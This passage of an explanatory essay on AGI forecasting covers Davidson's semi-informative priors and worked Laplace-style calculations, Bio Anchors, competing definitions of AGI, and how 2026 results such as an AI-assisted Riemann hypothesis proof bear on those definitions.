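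| Sutton | Computing power for search and learning | General methods that overtake built-in knowledge |
| Kokotajlo | Large networks and long training | AGI within years of brain-sized networks with a lifetime of training |

The early researchers had no good way to test these predictions. Inventors without an engine could study balance by gliding, and researchers with a slow computer can sometimes test a program by running it for longer. But by Moravec's estimate, a brain does the work of roughly 10²³ instructions in its first thirty years (about a billion seconds). A 1 MIPS computer would need about three billion years to carry them out. If AGI required anything like that much training, someone with the right program in 1975 could not have found out that it was right.

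A partial test came in 2012, when a neural network won the ImageNet photo-labelling contest by a wide margin. Its basic design and training method dated from the 1980s. The main differences were over a million labelled photographs and graphics chips that could process them, along with a few newer techniques. For this task at least, researchers had lacked data and computing power more than ideas. Deutsch could accept that without changing his mind, because labelling a photograph doesn't require a new explanation. To challenge his view, a network made much larger but trained in the same way would have to begin doing things that nobody had trained it to do.

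## Calculating AGI's odds from the years without it

The people who explained AI's early failures disagreed about what was missing, but a forecaster can set that dispute aside and ask how much the failures alone should lower the odds of AGI. Tom Davidson did this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, and learned each year only how many researchers were working on AI, how much computing power they used, and whether AGI existed yet. Davidson asked what probability this person should have given, at the start of 2021, to AGI by the end of 2036. He counted programs as AGI only if they cost no more than a person would for the same work.

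In the simplest version of his calculation, each year of research is a trial that might have produced AGI, so the years from 1957 to 2020 count as 64 failures. Nobody knows h, the chance that a single trial succeeds, so the calculation starts by assigning probabilities to a range of possible values, and each failure shifts probability towards the lower ones.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace showed how to calculate the odds of an event from its track record. He asked how confident you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if you know only that it has risen on each of the last N days. He assumed that the chance is the same every day and that, before the first day, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. His answer, the rule of succession, is (N + 1)/(N + 2). After three sunrises it gives 4/5, whereas using the share of past days with a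 sunrise would give certainty.

The same rule works for failures. After n failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1 / (n + 2).

One can derive this without calculus. One random number between 0 and 1 sets h, and each year gets another. A year is a success if its number is below h. After 64 failures, h is the lowest of 65 random numbers. The next year's number is equally likely to fall below all of them, above all of them or into any one of the 64 gaps between them. Only the lowest of these 66 places is a success, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/66.

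If 2021 failed too, the chance for 2022 would be 1/67, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years from 2021 to 2036 fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81,

because every number in between cancels. That leaves 16/81, or about 20 per cent, for AGI by the end of 2036.

Davidson rejects this answer because the same rule, applied in 1956 before any failures, would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50 per cent chance of AGI in the first year and a 91 per cent chance within ten. These early figures also depend on the length of a trial. The chance of success within ten years is 83 per cent with two-year trials and 99 per cent with one-month trials.

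Laplace's rule goes wrong because it uses no knowledge of the subject. In a shorter summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson points out that the rule would give the same forecast for a ladder to the moon. It lowers the odds of AGI arriving next year only because AGI has not arrived so far. But ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year, so people had good reason for doubt before they started. A forecast that leaves this out starts far too high, and 64 failures do not bring it down far enough.

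### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose four inputs. The most important is the first-trial probability, the chance that the first year of serious effort succeeds. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2, and Davidson's central value is 1/300. The forecaster also chooses when to start counting failures, what counts as a trial, and the number of "virtual successes", which controls how quickly failures lower the estimate.

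A virtual success is an imaginary result from before the first trial. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and one virtual success, the forecaster starts as if they had already seen 300 trials, one of which succeeded. After 64 real failures, the record is one success in 364. In general, if the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance that the next trial succeeds is

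1 / (N + n/v).

In the central case this is 1/364 for 2021, 1/365 for 2022 if 2021 fails, and so on. The chance that all sixteen years fail is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379,

which leaves 16/379, or 4.2 per cent, for AGI by the end of 2036.

If AI research had begun only at the end of 2020, the chance of success in its first sixteen years would be 16/315, or 5.1 per cent. Sixty-four years of failure therefore lower the estimate by less than one percentage point. The table gives the same comparison for other first-trial probabilities.

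| First-trial probability | AGI within 16 years, if nobody had tried before | AGI within 16 years, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.53% | 0.52% |

The failures should greatly lower the estimate of someone who expected AGI quickly, but they should barely change the estimate of someone who expected it to take centuries. Davidson concludes that they tend to rule out a probability above 15 per cent for AGI by 2036 but cannot justify one below 5 per cent. People who put it at 1 per cent may be right, but they need another reason, such as an initial expectation that AGI would take many centuries or knowledge of current AI systems that makes it look distant.

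The number of virtual successes and the starting date matter less. Someone who starts with a probability of 1/100 and then sees 100 failures will fall to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/1,100 with a tenth of one, and 1/110 with ten. Davidson considers the fall to 1/1,100 too large and the fall to 1/110 too small for something as uncertain as AGI, so he prefers values between a half and one. In the central case, using a half instead of one lowers the forecast from 4.2 to 3.6 per cent.

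A later starting date leaves out failed attempts that may have had no chance of success. Davidson considers starting in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as he thinks a brain has. Moravec would have agreed that the earlier attempts were hopeless. Counting 20 failures instead of 64 raises the central forecast only to 4.8 per cent, but it raises the forecast of someone who began at 1/50 from 12 to 19 per cent.

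Counting from an earlier date lowers the forecast. People have arguably been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, and starting there adds almost seven thousand years of failure and cuts the forecast to 0.2 per cent. But a year in the Bronze Age offered less chance of building AGI than a year in the 1960s. When Davidson weights each year by its technological progress, all the years before 1956 count as only about 139 modern ones, and the forecast is 3.1 per cent.

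### Where 1/300 comes from

The first-trial probability largely determines the forecast, so the forecast is only as reliable as the reasons for choosing that probability. Davidson used four reference classes and called all the arguments from them fairly weak.

Davidson gave most weight to ambitious technologies that an established scientific field was explicitly trying to build. He listed eleven scientific and technological successes, which took a median of 75 years to complete. For instance, physicists did not know of the strong nuclear force in 1930 but had built an atomic bomb by 1945. The list has a selection bias because it contains only successes. Davidson allowed for this in his cautious estimate of 1/300, which gives AGI a 25 per cent chance within 100 years of effort. His optimistic estimate was 1/50, which gives it an even chance within 50 years.

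AGI would also transform work and society, and he counts only two earlier developments that did so on a comparable scale, the start of farming and the Industrial Revolution. If such events are more likely in years of faster technological progress, their rarity suggests a first-trial probability below 1/130. He gets a similar limit from other technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. Giving each of them a first-trial probability much above 1/100 would mean predicting more breakthroughs in the next decade than seems believable.

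Finally, the research group AI Impacts found that a well-known unsolved mathematical conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in any given year. Davidson gave this the least weight because proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI. A past rate is also useful only while the conditions behind it last, and this one is a poor guide to mathematics now, since AI solved hundreds of open problems in 2026.

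From these classes he chose a range of 1/1,000 to 1/100, and said that others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. Within his range, the forecast for 2036 varies from 1.5 to 8.9 per cent, a far bigger difference than the 64 failures make. *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explanation of the method by Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, also notes that the conclusions depend very heavily on the choice of reference classes.

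### Counting researchers and computing power

A calendar year is a crude unit because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960, with far better computers. Davidson therefore repeats the calculation, counting each 1 per cent increase in the total researcher-years of work on AI as one trial. He uses percentages because nobody knows even roughly how much work AGI needs, and because ideas tend to become harder to find as a field matures.

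To link these trials to the earlier ones, he assumes that a typical field grows by 4.3 per cent a year, the average for American research since 1930. AI seemed to be growing by about 11 per cent, judging by the number of published papers. At that rate, a year of AI research contains about two and a half ordinary years' worth of trials. The 64 years to 2020 then count as roughly 160 failures, and the next sixteen as 40 more trials. The chance of success is about

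40 / (299 + 160 + 40) = 8 per cent,

or twice the result for calendar years. Faster growth increases the number of past failures as well as future trials, but with a first-trial probability as low as 1/300, the extra trials to come matter more.

Computing power has grown even faster. To compare it with research, Davidson used an OpenAI analysis of image recognition. Over seven years, better methods cut the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of 44, or about five and a half doublings. He estimated that total research effort doubled once in that time. He therefore treats a 5 per cent increase in the computing power of the largest training run as equivalent to a 1 per cent increase in research.

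He also tried starting from biology. He estimated that a brain does about 10²⁴ operations in its first thirty years, and that the brains of all our ancestors did about 10⁴¹ over the course of evolution. He assumed an even chance of AGI by the time one training run used as much computation as a lifetime, then made the same assumption for evolution. Surprisingly, the evolution version gives the higher probability of AGI by 2036, about 17 per cent against 12, because he combined it with a late start, ignoring every system trained with less than about two weeks of a brain's computation. The largest run by 2020, for OpenAI's GPT-3, used only a few hundred times that amount, so there were few failures to count.

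The table gives his estimates for AGI by 2036 with each kind of trial.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in total research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The last row depends on how much companies will spend. Davidson considered cases where the largest training run by 2036 would cost $100 million, which he called conservative, or $100 billion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so spending passed the conservative figure within two years.

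### Leaving room for infeasibility

So far the calculation assumes that AGI will arrive eventually if people keep increasing their efforts. Davidson gives the possibility that AGI is infeasible a starting weight of 10 per cent in his central and high estimates and 20 per cent in his low one. He thinks it should not be much larger, because human brains show that general intelligence is possible.

The failures then raise this weight. In the central case, the chance of 64 failures if AGI is feasible is 299/363, or 82 per cent. If it is infeasible, they were certain. A starting weight of 20 per cent therefore becomes

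0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.82) = 23 per cent.

This small change is a useful result for anyone who thinks that decades of disappointment show that AGI is infeasible. Someone with a first-trial probability of 1/10 would have raised their probability that AGI is infeasible from 20 to 67 per cent, but only because they had expected AGI so soon.

Davidson finds the larger shift implausible and takes it as a reason to avoid high first-trial probabilities. That seems backwards, since someone who sincerely expected AGI within a decade or two should lose much of their confidence after 64 years without it. But they could conclude that AGI will take longer than they thought, rather than that it is infeasible. Another of Davidson's calculations starts with equal weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. After the failures, the weights are 7, 36 and 56 per cent, so most of the weight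 lost by 1/10 moves to 1/1,000.

He combines the different versions in the same way. For his central estimate, he starts with weights, chosen by intuition, of 30 per cent on each of the three kinds of trial and 10 per cent on AGI being infeasible. He then lowers the weight of any version that had made AGI by 2020 more likely, because AGI had not arrived by then. The result is a probability of about 8 per cent for AGI by 2036 and 20 per cent by 2100. The probability for 2036 is 1 per cent with his most cautious inputs and 18 per cent with his most aggressive ones.

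### Objections and replies

A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method "useless" because nobody can identify a first trial at building AGI, let alone give it a sensible probability. Davidson argues in his report that one need not think about the first year at all. He chose a first-year probability of 1/300 by asking how likely AGI was within 50 or 100 years of serious effort. If trials lasted a month, the same judgement would give a first-trial probability of about 1/3,600, and the forecast would be almost the same. This gives the number a meaning, but the judgement about 50 or 100 years still needs a basis.

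Davidson largely accepts the criticism of his reference classes. His reviewers suggested others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold cheaply, which would have given lower odds of AGI. He replies that using a few imperfect classes is better than using none. He also suggests testing whether the method would have given roughly the right probabilities for the technologies that people in 1920 expected to transform the century. Until someone runs this test, nobody knows how accurate the method is. The economist Robin Hanson opened his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by contrasting ideal mathematical papers, which state all their assumptions at the start, with papers that make readers dig for them.

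It is also unrealistic to treat each year as a separate attempt with the same chance of success. Research builds on earlier research, so AGI was surely less likely in 1957 than in 1987, yet on the simple model 1957 was the likeliest year of all. Davidson replies with a model in which AGI needs several separate achievements. Suppose that it needs two, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100. The chance of having both within 100 years is about 25 per cent, as in the central case. The chance of having both by 2020 was 15 per cent, and by 2036 it is 20 per cent. If they had not both arrived by 2020, the chance that they will by 2036 is

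(0.20 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15),

or 5.4 per cent before rounding, compared with 4.2 in the simple model. With a hundred achievements it is 6.9 per cent.

This reply works only for someone who doesn't know how many achievements are still missing. Suppose an expert could show that three were missing in 2020, that they were independent, and that each had a 20 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, the chance Laplace's rule gives. The chance of all three arriving by then would be 0.2³, or 0.8 per cent. Knowing what is missing can therefore matter much more than counting the years, as Chanute's list of ten problems did for flight.

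Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who reviewed the report, thought it was the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI would arrive, but he objected to expressing the answer as a single probability. A 50% chance can describe a coin that someone has tested thoroughly or one they know nothing about, and a decision-maker may want to treat the two differently. Halpern would keep several probability estimates, each with its own weight, and choose the action that limits possible regret.

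Davidson's reply includes an example in which this changes the decision. Investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Of five equally credible views, one is that AGI is near and four are that it is far. The average value of investing is 3/5, which is less than 1, so someone who goes by the average won't invest. But the most they could lose by investing is 1, and the most they could lose by not investing is 2, so Halpern's rule favours investing. Davidson agreed that this was worth studying, but said that comparing such rules properly would take a much more ambitious report that worked out the value of each possible action.

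### The calculation at the end of 2026

If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 70 failures instead of 64. In the central case with calendar years, the chance for 2027 is 1/370, and the chance of AGI in the ten years to the end of 2036 is

10 / 379 = 2.6 per cent.

This is well below the 4.2 per cent that the same inputs gave at the start of 2021, almost entirely because fewer years remain. The chance of AGI within the next sixteen years, to the end of 2042, is 16/385, which still rounds to 4.2 per cent. Davidson calculated in advance that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his combined estimate for 2036 would fall from 8 to 4.6 per cent.

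The person in isolation would get 10/379 whether the best AI of 2026 could barely play draughts or had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Davidson deliberately excluded what AI systems can do and how quickly they are improving, along with expert opinion, comparisons between networks and brains, and theorems about what computers can learn. He meant the result as a starting point for people to revise after looking at that evidence. In 2021 he thought the evidence should lower the probability for the next few years, because the best systems were still far from AGI.

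He also said that counting years is the wrong way to predict the release of the next iPhone once Apple has announced the date, or when a steadily rising quantity will reach a given level. In the autumn of 1902, the gliders at Kitty Hawk were much better evidence about when powered flight would arrive than the centuries of failure, which would have suggested that success the next year was unlikely.

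## Judging whether AI's run of failures has ended

Even for flight, the date of success depends on the definition. The Wrights took off from a track into a headwind in 1903, but some people still credit Alberto Santos-Dumont, who took off on wheels in Paris in 1906. Those dates are only three years apart. AGI arrived in 2023 under one definition and is still well in the future under another, so it is best to choose a definition before looking at the results.

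### Definitions of success

Davidson's definition is demanding because it requires AGI to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person, at no greater cost. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a lower standard, "Minimal AGI", which is an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. It would not have to design a bridge, for example, because a typical person cannot. Legg would first test the agent on many tasks for which typical human performance is known. Then he would give teams of people a month or two to find an ordinary task it fails.

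Deutsch's definition is about creating new explanations. In September 2025, Sam Altman asked him whether a future model would qualify if it worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would join quantum physics to gravity, and could explain how it did it. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that Deutsch answered "I think it would, yes". The model would also have to explain why it chose that problem, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. Deutsch thinks human thinking is mainly about choosing what to care about, not turning prompts into output.

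Few people could pass a test like that, but Deutsch thinks ordinary people create explanations too. In Sana Labs' podcast transcript *David Deutsch*, he rejects the idea that learners simply receive knowledge from other people. He says a child has to guess what people mean from their speech and behaviour, so everyone ends up with a slightly different version of their native language.

AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig set the lowest standard in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). Earlier programs did one job each, whereas the language models of 2023 could discuss almost any topic, work in many languages and follow instructions for tasks nobody had planned for. They expected people to look back on these models as the first AGI despite their flaws, just as people now regard the ENIAC of 1945 as the first general-purpose electronic computer. This is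 a fair use of the word "general", but it leaves out how well the models did the tasks, which also matters to someone deciding whether to prepare for machines that can replace workers.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In one equivalent form, it limits the error in a standard estimate of how many primes there are up to x. For all but small x, the error is less than

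√x log x / 8π.

There are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, so the estimate is wrong there by at most about 1.1 million.

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes it as about 17 million lines in Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. Within a day he had confirmed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker had accepted it. On 25 November Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which six checkers accepted.

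The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence than the hundreds of open problems AI had already solved, because people had named it in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that it was the result people had most often named as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. According to the same article, forecasters a week earlier still expected a proof in 2035. People had also named other targets, including P versus NP, which remains open.

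In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them in arguably the hardest kind of mental work. Even so, a single proof cannot meet Davidson's definition or Legg's, because both require a wide range of abilities. A person who could prove the Riemann hypothesis could almost certainly also learn an office job, but a machine that could prove it might not be able to. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that AI does not think or reason as people do and that researchers need better ways to measure what it can do.

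The proof comes closer to meeting Deutsch's definition. Alpöge chose the problem, which he had hoped to solve since he was a student, and steered Claude towards combining ideas that had worked in a simpler setting. Claude then did much of the creative work by suggesting steps he had not foreseen, in areas of mathematics he had not mastered.

It is less clear that anyone yet has an explanation. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. Rubinstein's guide for human readers was still unfinished on 22 November, and its 265 pages reduce the hypothesis to thirteen other statements without proving any of them outright. The philosophers' complaint about what mathematicians have gained so far is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the machine failed at the task,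 because Lean can confirm that the theorem is true whether or not anyone understands why. Sernau's version is more than 200 times shorter than one posted five days earlier, so a readable account may not take long.

Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, describes a fellow researcher who told him, within a week of the news, that AI cannot be creative because it has never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. He is right about this researcher, whose standard would rule out nearly every mathematician who ever lived. The charge would be unfair to Deutsch, because the test he accepted in 2025 already included the choice of problem.

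### Paid work

Applying Davidson's definition requires evidence about ordinary jobs. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents 240 projects that freelancers had already done for pay, such as animations, architectural drawings and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken a professional more than about 11 hours. Human judges rated the best agent's work at least as good as the professional's on 2.5 per cent of the projects.

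*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, reports a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with about 21 per cent each for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5. With 240 projects, chance could move a score of 41.3 by about six points either way, which is small compared with the rise.

The odds of success on a project rose from 1:39 to about 7:10, a 27-fold increase in just over a year. If they rose by the same factor again, agents would succeed on 95 per cent of projects by around the end of 2027. This extrapolates from only two scores, and the last projects may be hard for some reason that the earlier ones were not. But Davidson preferred this kind of evidence to counting years.

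By Davidson's definition, AI had not yet succeeded. The best agent failed on well over half the projects, and the index leaves out work that involves clients or teamwork, which may be harder for agents. The score also doesn't show whether the agent cost less than the freelancer.

The same number means something different under Legg's definition. Most people would also fail most of these projects, because they have never learned animation or architecture, so an agent could fail 59 per cent of them and still be a Minimal AGI. But an ordinary person can learn such a job over months of practice and correction. An agent that could not do this would fail Legg's test, and the index does not measure this ability. These results therefore cannot settle whether Minimal AGI has arrived. To settle that, someone would have to run the search for ordinary tasks that the agent fails.

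### More computing power or better methods?

By any of these definitions, AI is much closer to success than it was in 2020, and the reasons for its progress bear on why earlier researchers failed. A forecast from 2020, known as Bio Anchors, helps to separate these reasons. Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, used comparisons with the brain and with evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train an AGI. She then projected when anyone could afford that much, which put AGI in the 2050s.

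In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander compares Cotra's forecast of "effective" computing power, and a 2023 update by Davidson, with figures from Epoch AI. Effective computing power is the number of operations in a training run multiplied by how efficiently the method uses them, so a method that needs half as many operations for the same result counts as a doubling.

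| Growth per year | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the largest training runs | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of methods | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective computing power | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Differences in annual growth compound over time. At 3.6 times a year, a trillionfold increase takes about 22 years, but at 10.7 times it takes 12. Davidson's update put the median date for AGI at 2043. When John Crox recalculated it with Epoch's figures, the date moved to 2030.

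Cotra and Davidson were nearly right about how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. About three quarters of the error, measured in logarithms so that the factors add up, came from underestimating how quickly methods would improve. Cotra had relied mainly on the study of image recognition that Davidson also used, in which methods became about 1.7 times as efficient each year. She lowered this to 1.3 because she expected progress towards AGI to be slower than on a narrow task that researchers could aim at directly. Later research found that the pace varies about tenfold between tasks. It is slow where researchers have already made the easy improvements, as in image recognition, and fast on the hardest tasks.

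Cotra had said that this was the part of the model she had spent the least time on. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed out at the time that the whole forecast might depend on one or two such guesses, although he thought the decisive one was how long computers would keep getting cheaper. Her model gave AGI less than a 10 per cent chance of arriving as soon as the typical forecaster now expects.

On the same logarithmic scale, extra computing power accounts for 54 per cent of the actual growth and better methods for 46 per cent. The contribution of better methods, which are new knowledge, seems to support those who said that knowledge was what AI lacked, but the measure assumes that a better method is worth a fixed multiple of computing power. If that assumption holds, a builder who didn't know the new methods could have reached the same result with the old ones and a bigger computer. After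 six years of threefold annual gains, that computer would need to be about 730 times as powerful.

Knowledge of that kind reduces how much of an input is needed, as the Wrights' propellers reduced the engine power their aircraft needed. Their knowledge of how to balance the aircraft was different, because no engine could make up for the lack of it. The important question is whether any of AI's new methods provide knowledge that more input couldn't replace.

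The most likely candidate for a new approach appeared in about 2024, when companies began training models to work through a problem at length before answering. Alexander treats this as one of only two breaks in the trends, but not as the kind of new approach that Yudkowsky had expected to overtake Cotra's calculations. He may be underrating it. Researchers can measure how much computing power a method saves only on tasks that the old method can also do. Nobody has shown that a network trained in the style of 2020 could prove the Riemann hypothesis with 730 times the computing power, or even a million times. Researchers could train old and new designs at several smaller sizes to see whether the new design keeps saving the same multiple of computing power or the old one stops improving.

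The record since 2020 still favours Moravec and Sutton, who thought general methods would improve as computers did. It counts heavily against Dreyfus and Lighthill, who expected larger computers to bring little progress in everyday language. The record is mixed for Yudkowsky. The new approach he predicted has not appeared, but he had argued that AGI would come before the 2050s either way, because people would look for better methods if existing ones were too slow. Alexander thinks this reasoning has held up.

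### Aircraft and the Moon

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, accepts that AI has made great progress but thinks its current methods won't lead to human-level intelligence. In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, written in about 2020, he compares the work from 1956 onwards to balloons, kites and gliders. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, then provided an engine light enough for AI to fly. He expected AI to change the world as much as aircraft did. In his analogy, though, human-level intelligence is on the Moon, and nobody will get there by improving aircraft for another hundred years, because the trip takes rockets, which work on different principles.

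Brooks adds that we don't know how deep our "gravity well" is. A planet of the same density as the Earth but twice its diameter would have twice the surface gravity, and a rocket would need twice the speed to reach orbit. The rocket equation shows how much harder this would be. If v is the speed a rocket must reach and u the speed of its exhaust, then

weight at launch / weight at burnout = e^(v/u).

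If v is 7.9 kilometres a second and u is 4.4, the ratio for the Earth is about 6, ignoring air resistance. It would be 36 on the larger planet and about 1,300 on one four times as wide as the Earth. If human-level intelligence is like this, a project that seems merely difficult could be hopeless because the problem has been misjudged by a modest amount.

The analogy with flight is a useful warning that rising scores may level off. Aircraft flew higher and higher for decades after 1903, but the record for an ordinary jet, about 38 kilometres, dates from 1977. Anyone extending the early trend would have expected jets to leave the atmosphere.

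Engineers know why airplanes can't fly to the Moon. Wings need air to push on and jet engines need its oxygen, and neither is available in space. Brooks doesn't identify anything that neural networks similarly lack. He also says that he started with his belief and then looked for an analogy to fit it, so the analogy explains his view more than it supports it. One of his readers objected that the space between the Earth and the Moon is empty, whereas there are many useful machines between existing AI and human-level AI, and each may teach builders something about the next. The freelance projects fit this objection better than they fit Brooks's analogy.

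If a neural network clearly descended from today's passed Legg's test, Brooks would be wrong. He could avoid that conclusion by saying that any new method it used was a fundamentally different technology, as the rocket was, so it would help if he said beforehand which changes would count. If scores levelled off as the altitude record did, and stayed far below human performance while computing power kept growing, that would be evidence for Brooks and against Moravec and Sutton.

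### Deutsch and language models

Deutsch still thought in December 2025 that the field was "nowhere near" AGI and that language models were not the way to reach it (*David Deutsch*, The Spectator, 2025). He accepted that the models can seem human, but said that people also see human qualities in their pets.

Some of his followers go further and say that language models can only rearrange what is in their training data, whereas Darwin did not find natural selection by averaging beak measurements. They compare expecting a mind to emerge from a larger network to the old belief that maggots form out of meat. They also cite Popper's argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could predict a discovery in full would already have made it.

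Popper's argument against predicting discoveries holds for their content but not for their dates. Häggström said in September 2025 that if anyone settled the Riemann hypothesis soon, AI would probably be involved, and he didn't need to know the proof to be right. The forecasters who expected the hypothesis to be settled in 2035 were wrong, but their error shows only that such forecasts are difficult, not that they are impossible.

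The claim about rearranging data is now hard to defend, because no one had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to copy. If the proof counts as a rearrangement of known mathematics, so do most human proofs. Deutsch's own position is easier to defend, because he asks for a machine that chooses its own problems, and Alpöge chose this one.

Deutsch's test has the advantage that Altman proposed it and Deutsch accepted it before the results of 2026. But if a company trained a model to look for important open problems and give reasons for picking one, Deutsch might say that the company had chosen the motivation. People also begin with interests they did not choose, such as hunger and curiosity, so he would need to explain why training differs from inheritance. Unless he does, his followers can dismiss any choice a machine makes. The clearest evidence against them would be a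 model that solved quantum gravity without being asked to.

### Forecasts of different milestones

Forecasts of AGI disagree less than they appear to. On 25 November 2026 Legg put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 per cent, and provisionally at 65, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Two days later the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040, but for full automation, in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil also gave about a 20 per cent chance that AI would improve rapidly and surpass every human expert before 2029.

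These views are compatible. Doing what people typically can is much easier than beating every expert, so an agent that can do the former should be more likely to arrive by any given date. Full automation takes longer still if companies have to reorganise their work or if the last few jobs are unusually hard to automate. Similarly, airlines did not carry large numbers of passengers across the Atlantic until about half a century after the Wrights flew.

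The main disagreement is about how long the steps between milestones will take. Alexander puts most current forecasts of AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and says those with later dates mostly expect existing methods to fail. Forecasts also change quickly with the news. Several prominent forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in early 2026, so a forecast is of little use unless we know when the forecaster made it and how they defined AGI.
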